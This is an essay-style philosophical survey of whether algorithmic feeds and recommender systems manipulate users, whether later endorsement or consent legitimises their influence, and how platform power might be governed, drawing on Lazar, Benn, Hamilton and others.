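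Ruth probably treated the posts at the top of her feed as the most important. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy suggests that a mental process is part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation. Trusting the order of stories works fairly well with a newspaper whose editor puts the most important story first, but badly with a feed that ranks posts by how likely she is to reply. By Levy's account, she was reasoning all winter, but from a misleading signal of importance.

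### Is later endorsement a good test?

Ruth kept her opinion after learning about the feed, which is evidence that the opinion fits her values. If the feed had drawn her into a cause she despised, finding out would have given her a chance to drop it. The evidence is stronger because she also read some of the posts she had missed. In the bookshop experiment, most readers who had kept their book also stood by it after learning which titles had sponsors, but they had little at stake.

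Her endorsement is much weaker evidence that she would have reached the same view without the feed. She may have started following campaigners she found there, as users did when researchers switched on X's algorithm, and she will still see their posts while she reconsiders. The experiment on end-of-life care also suggests that a past influence can continue to affect people after they are told about it.

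Researchers could test this for feeds. Suppose they randomly assign 100 renters to a ranked feed and 100 to a chronological one, and after six months 60 in the ranked group and 50 in the chronological group support a rent cap. Both groups then get the same explanation of the feeds and the same balanced set of articles, and answer again a month later. If support in the ranked group falls to 50, disclosure has removed the effect. If the figures stay at 60 and 50, about ten of the 60 supporters hold the view only because of the feed, even if all 60 sincerely endorse it, and interviews could not identify which ten.

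Such a gap would confirm Klenk and Hancock's point that influence can shape a person's endorsement as well as their opinion, but it wouldn't show that the ten had lost their autonomy. Two groups who read the same library books in a different order might also end up disagreeing, and nobody would say the librarian had taken away their autonomy. To judge whether the ten had lost theirs, we would also need to know whether the posts that persuaded them were true, whether the feed had exploited a weakness, and whether they would still change their minds for a better argument.

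Later endorsement also can't supply consent that was missing at the time. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking her lacks permission, even if she is later glad of the operation. Similarly, Ruth can sincerely hold her view on rents without having agreed to how the company chose what she read.

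## Is the problem influence or power?

Neither Ruth nor anyone else on the platform agreed to how the company chose what they read. If an engineer at X cuts the weight on replies from 5 to 1, everyone's algorithmic feed changes. The change may not mislead anyone, and people may even prefer the new order. Some philosophers therefore think critics should ask what gives the company the right to decide, rather than whether the feed manipulated each user.

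In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue for this change of subject. By "automated influence" they mean using AI to collect people's data and target attempts to change their behaviour, as in advertising, search results and recommendations. They distinguish objections about what a company does to one person from structural objections, which concern how power, knowledge and money end up distributed once millions of people use a system. They find the structural objection stronger for privacy, exploitation and manipulation.

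### Other people's data

Benn and Lazar doubt that a listener has a natural right to sole control of the record of songs she plays, because the record is partly about her and partly about the service that plays them. They also think it isn't wrong in itself for the service to infer a sensitive fact about her, such as her sexuality, from harmless facts it obtained fairly, though acting on the inference may be wrong.

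Benn and Lazar's best argument about privacy concerns consent. A company can train a model to predict sensitive facts about a population using data from perhaps 20 per cent of it. Suppose a million people use a site and 200,000 of them share everything. The company can then make similar predictions about the other 800,000 from the limited data any browser sends, such as the device type and internet address. Refusing to share gains those people almost nothing, and their only real alternative is to stay off the internet. Benn and Lazar conclude that consent given in these conditions doesn't authorise the tracking. If they are right, clicking "accept" wouldn't be valid consent even if the cookie banner displayed "accept" and "reject" equally prominently.

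They probably underestimate how much refusing tracking achieves. The beauty retailer's campaign showed how poor a guess based on a single "like" can be, and someone who refuses tracking withholds a long browsing history. But they are right that other people's choices partly determine what a company can learn about her.

One person's data is worth almost nothing, so free email or search may seem a fair return for it rather than exploitation. Benn and Lazar compare a tech company to someone who buys the pieces of a priceless jigsaw from millions of people and then spends a fortune assembling it. It isn't obvious that the buyer has exploited any one seller. But users together have supplied something enormously valuable, and the companies alone decide what to do with it. During the Covid pandemic, for example, executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health when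 governments wanted data from people's phones.

### Many small manipulations

Benn and Lazar hold that it is manipulation to influence someone by undermining her ability to choose in line with her goals, whether or not the influence is hidden. Such influence subordinates her will and treats her as an inferior. They think manipulation is more serious if it is likely to work and if it leaves her with a much worse option. By both measures, most online influence is minor. An advert rarely changes what a given person does, someone steered between two similar products loses little, and a single vote almost never decides an election. They make an exception for cases where a system's recommendations have distorted someone's whole picture of the world.

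Influence that has little chance of changing any one person's behaviour can still shift a group. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". The imagined Michigan campaign that switched 5,000 votes out of a million would be an example. Hardly any of those voters would have lost much individually, but a few people at the campaign would have come close to settling a question that the whole state should have decided.

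The same can happen in shopping. Each customer who follows Amazon's Prime badge may get a good deal, but their purchases together help drive Amazon's competitors out of business.

Benn and Lazar also argue that an unlikely manipulation wrongs its victim less than a reliable one. Suppose one trick is certain to work on Ann. Another has a one in 200 chance of working on each of 200 people, and it works only on Ben. Suppose also that Ben's complaint is as serious as Ann's. If a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one with the same odds, then the 199 people who ignored the trick have nearly as serious a complaint as Ann too. That seems absurd, so Ben's complaint must be weaker than hers.

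The claim about failed attempts is the doubtful step. A pedestrian hit by a careless driver has a much stronger complaint than the people the driver narrowly missed, although the driver put them all at the same risk. Benn and Lazar themselves accept that the damage to Ben's autonomy doesn't depend on the odds. A more convincing reason why Ben was not gravely wronged is that he had so little at stake.

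The claim about groups also depends on evidence that there are small effects to add up. An experiment with a few thousand people could easily miss a change in one voter out of 200, so the null results on feeds and tailored messages neither rule out stochastic manipulation nor support it. Benn and Lazar write that automated influence has "surely played a significant role" in recent political upheaval, but the experiments don't justify that much confidence.

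They also make an argument that doesn't depend on the influence working. They imagine that some citizens might be Cylons, the robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* that look human and can be reprogrammed remotely. Even if only a few were, people would find it hard to debate in good faith with anyone who might be one. Similarly, people who believe that algorithms have programmed their opponents may stop listening to them. Only the companies know how effective the influence is, which makes the suspicion hard to dispel. The argument is plausible, but it also counts against critics who exaggerate what algorithms can do, because they spread the same distrust.

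Benn and Lazar conclude that the deepest problem is legitimacy. Uncoordinated private choices have given a few companies power over public life, and the companies can justify it only by users' individual consent. But one tenant cannot authorise a landlord to put a camera in a shared stairwell. On this view, a user's click on "I agree" can be informed and voluntary and still fail to permit what the company does, because the decision wasn't that user's alone to make.

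### Platforms that govern

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) compares this power to government. Lazar uses "Algorithmic City" to mean all the relationships between people that run through software such as social networks, online markets and chatbots. He calls these kinds of software algorithmic intermediaries.

Laws shape relationships from outside, whereas an intermediary shapes them from within. Meta's virtual world, for instance, has a personal boundary that makes it impossible for users to grope one another's avatars, while a rule would only forbid it. Languages and economic systems also shape what people can do, but nobody can change them at will. An intermediary can be changed that way. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, could change what billions of people see by deciding to show less divisive political material on Facebook.

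Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of a community. He argues that it is justified only if the ruler uses power for good ends, follows fair procedures and has the right to rule. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts, often seems to meet the first two requirements. But it exists only because Facebook decided to create it, so in Lazar's view it lacks the right to rule users.

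Fair procedure is harder to secure in software than in law. People can't follow a law they have never heard of, so a government that wants them to obey willingly has to publish its laws. People can also break a law publicly in protest. Lazar imagines an online society called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have made every forbidden act impossible. It needs no police or published rules. Its inhabitants could still ask who gave the designers the right to choose what to forbid, but they could disobey only if the designers had provided a way. A ranked feed is similar in some ways. A post ranked 900th breaks no rule, and its author may never learn its rank or have anything to appeal against.

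This argument is narrower than it may seem. Lazar distinguishes governing from ordinary influence, such as a targeted advert, which sells something without enforcing a norm. The sponsored bookseller would presumably count as ordinary influence too. Ranking political posts is closer to governing, because it affects which citizens get heard.

Platforms also can't imprison or conscript anyone. Lazar grants that they have less power than states, but he thinks their decisions still matter because very few people make them and they affect many people in many parts of life. Platforms' role in politics is growing but far from total. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* (2025) cites a survey in which 18 per cent of Americans named social media as their preferred source of news in 2024, six percentage points more than a year earlier.

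### Power that nobody has used

A slave with a kind master may live for years without interference, but the master could interfere at any time. Republican political theory (unrelated to the American party) holds that the slave is unfree all along. Hamilton (2025) applies this idea to platforms in *Digital Domination*, using the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices, at will and with impunity.

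People who are dominated may change their behaviour before anyone interferes with them, as a slave does when he flatters his master. Hamilton gives the example of a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who uses a private browser so that adverts for rings don't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Little is at stake, but he is adapting to a system he can't control. The stakes are higher in politics. If the owner of a feed could turn it against a candidate without being accountable to anyone, the users would be dominated even if the owner never did so.

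Hamilton accepts that some studies have found less harm than people feared, including the one that sent bots to follow YouTube's recommendations. He replies that domination depends on what companies could do. The finding that turning off X's algorithm changed nobody's politics therefore doesn't refute his argument. The argument also doesn't rely on his claim that Cambridge Analytica swayed elections in the United States and Britain, which the evidence doesn't support.

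Some null results would refute it, though. Pettit's definition requires a real capacity to interfere, so if researchers tried every way of biasing a feed and never changed anyone's choices, the owner would have no power over those choices. The most relevant experiments are therefore the ones in which researchers introduced the bias themselves. Moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed changed people's feelings towards the other party, and instructing a chatbot to sell certain books more than doubled the share of people who chose them. These results are little evidence of what companies do, but they show a real capacity to interfere, though a modest one compared with a slave owner's.

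Pettit defines interference as a more or less deliberate attempt to make someone's choices worse. The conservative slant in X's feed wouldn't count as interference if it was a by-product of optimizing for engagement, but the owner's ability to introduce a slant on purpose would still be domination.

### Do platforms give people what they want?

The usual defence of recommender systems is that they learn what people like and show them more of it. According to Khosrowi and Beck's *Like It or Not* (2026), this is the dominant account in the research literature, and it is a moral justification as well as a description. It assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes their lives go better. Khosrowi and Beck call the justification defective because the field has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related. They say researchers instead refer vaguely to outdated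 economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

The defence has to show both that a click reveals a preference and that satisfying the preference benefits the user. As Brown pointed out, a user's behaviour can misrepresent what she wants. She may also want to keep scrolling at two in the morning and be worse off for it. Yet *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) explains that the standard tests of these systems treat behaviour as an accurate measure of satisfaction. A system can pass these tests without anyone checking whether its users are glad they used it.

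Preferences may also come from the system itself. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) notes that using a recommender helps to shape what people want. The imagined user in the earlier example originally preferred cooking videos but came to click on 90 per cent of the angry political ones. By the end, the system satisfied her preferences very well, after changing them. The number of clicks can't show whether it benefited her, because that depends on whether her old or new tastes should count.

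A defender could reply that nobody needs a theory of welfare to know that most people would rather have a ranked list than a random one. People's choices are also often better evidence of what they want than an expert's opinion about what is good for them. Both points are fair, but a random list is a low standard. A better test would compare the feed with one built from what users say they want, and ask people some weeks later which they were happier with. Khosrowi and Beck propose a research programme to give recommender systems a sounder theory of welfare, but they don't conclude that recommendations make people worse off.

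Even if it succeeded, it would not answer Lazar's question about who has the right to rule, since a kind master may also give people what they want without having that right.

### Staying by choice

Platforms seem to have a better claim to consent than states do, because users can leave them more easily. Hamilton replies that to avoid data collection altogether, people would have to give up basic services such as email, often including ones they need for work. Someone who deletes her accounts is also still governed by politicians chosen by people who kept theirs. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) adds that the usual alternatives for political speech, such as newspaper columns and podcasts, are less accessible to ordinary speakers or less relevant.

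Lazar objects that staying on a platform shows consent only if there was a reasonable alternative, and that a choice between two badly run platforms gives neither authority. He also thinks that telling users to "take it or leave it" fails to treat them as equals, even when leaving is easy.

These replies work better for some services than others. Someone who distrusts a bookselling chatbot can try another shop in a minute, but she would find it much harder to leave the social network all her friends use. Secrecy also matters, even if the real problem is power. Customers can't leave over steering they don't know about, so hidden influence weakens the threat of leaving that is supposed to keep companies honest.

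More competition would give people better platforms to switch to, which is roughly what Cory Doctorow wants. But *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) explains that big platforms tend to stay big because more users produce more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts still more users. Outside developers who want to offer a rival ranking need records of user behaviour, which platforms refuse to share, citing competition and data protection law.

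Lazar also warns, in disagreement with Doctorow, that competition can make platforms harder to govern. A platform that spends little on moderation may outcompete one that spends heavily. Competition usually improves shops, but if people can easily leave a platform, they may never have to obey its rules.

### Would every large medium dominate?

Newspapers and television channels can also slant what they show, and their audiences can't vote out the owners. Hamilton accepts that they may dominate people too, but leaves them for others to criticise. That is consistent, but it makes domination by platforms seem much less special. Herman and Chomsky criticised concentrated ownership of the press long before social media feeds existed.

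Lazar's account better explains the difference between a platform and a newspaper. A rival can see a newspaper's front page and object to it. A platform can change millions of separate feeds at once, and it controls how its users reach one another. These are differences of degree, but they are a reason to treat a platform more strictly than a newspaper of similar size.

Lazar rejects the republican ideal, partly because he thinks removing every possibility of interference is impossible and undesirable. He wants to reduce the risk of wrongful interference and protect equality and people's collective control over their society. This standard is easier to apply, because an independent audit that makes abuse much less likely is an improvement even if a determined owner could still get round it.

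The more serious objection is that somebody has to control the ranking, and a government that took over would gain the same power to steer. Benn and Lazar think giving national governments access to that power would be even worse than leaving it with the companies, because governments already have so much. Hamilton's own examples of corporate power support their fear, because the pressure came from governments. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya minority, and X censored some posts at the request of Turkey's leaders before an election.

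Companies can also object that ranking is their own speech. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes American court cases in which judges reasoned that a platform is, in a sense, speaking when it moderates posts. If the same reasoning applies to ranking, a law that dictates the order of posts would restrict the platform's speech. *Democracy Needs Reach* compares large platforms to cafés, which, unlike private hosts, can't exclude people by race. This comparison supports a right to use a platform, but less clearly a right to a prominent place in its ranking.

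### Four ways to handle the reply weight

Suppose the public learns that X's reply weight of 5 favours posts that start arguments. What should happen next depends on what was wrong.

If the problem was secrecy, X has largely solved it by publishing the weight. But X seems to have changed some of its weights since then, without needing outside approval. People can object to what X publishes, but the company doesn't have to act on their complaints. The experiments on disclosure also suggest that an influence may still affect people who know about it.

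Banning manipulative techniques fits the view that the wrong is done to individuals. The significant-harm test in the EU's AI Act would probably exclude the reply weight but not a chatbot that pushes payday loans. Someone talked into such a loan has a serious complaint of her own, which the structural view can understate.

User-chosen ranking would let each person set her own reply weight. Hamilton wants recommendations to come with explanations and to be easier to override. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* favours recommenders that work without a platform's store of behavioural data, which could make users less dependent on the platform. But the firm that supplies the new recommender could also steer people, as the sponsored bookseller did. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) concludes from an experiment that letting consumers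 choose their algorithm is not a straightforward way to curb abuse, though platforms might be able to charge for better algorithms. One user's choice also doesn't change the feeds other people keep, which can still affect how those people vote.

Democratic control answers that last problem most directly. *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (Aytac, 2024) proposes Citizen Boards of Governance, in which randomly selected citizens would have authority over large platforms' algorithms. Aytac argues that these boards would restrain the companies without giving governments too much power. Such a board could cut the reply weight after hearing from users and engineers, and would have a better claim to speak for the public than a chief executive. But it would still be steering people, including those who liked the arguments. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* cites mathematical results,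 such as Kenneth Arrow's theorem about combining people's rankings, to explain why no technical method can, in general, determine the right trade-off between users.

Another proposal is to control recommendations less. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* warns that letting states choose a platform's recommender would invite abuse, and suggests that they might limit the size of platforms instead. *Democracy Needs Reach* defends "recommendation floors", which would guarantee people's political speech some visibility. It responds to the worry about users' agency by pointing out that users could scroll past posts they didn't want, but a company accused of slanting its feed could say the same.

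Any democratic solution also requires deciding which public is in charge. Hamilton wants more supranational institutions like the European Union, because national ones can't hold global companies to account. Lazar points out that a state can't confer authority over people who don't belong to it. A board of Dutch citizens might reasonably set the reply weight for Dutch users, but many of the posts and replies in their feeds would come from people the board doesn't represent.
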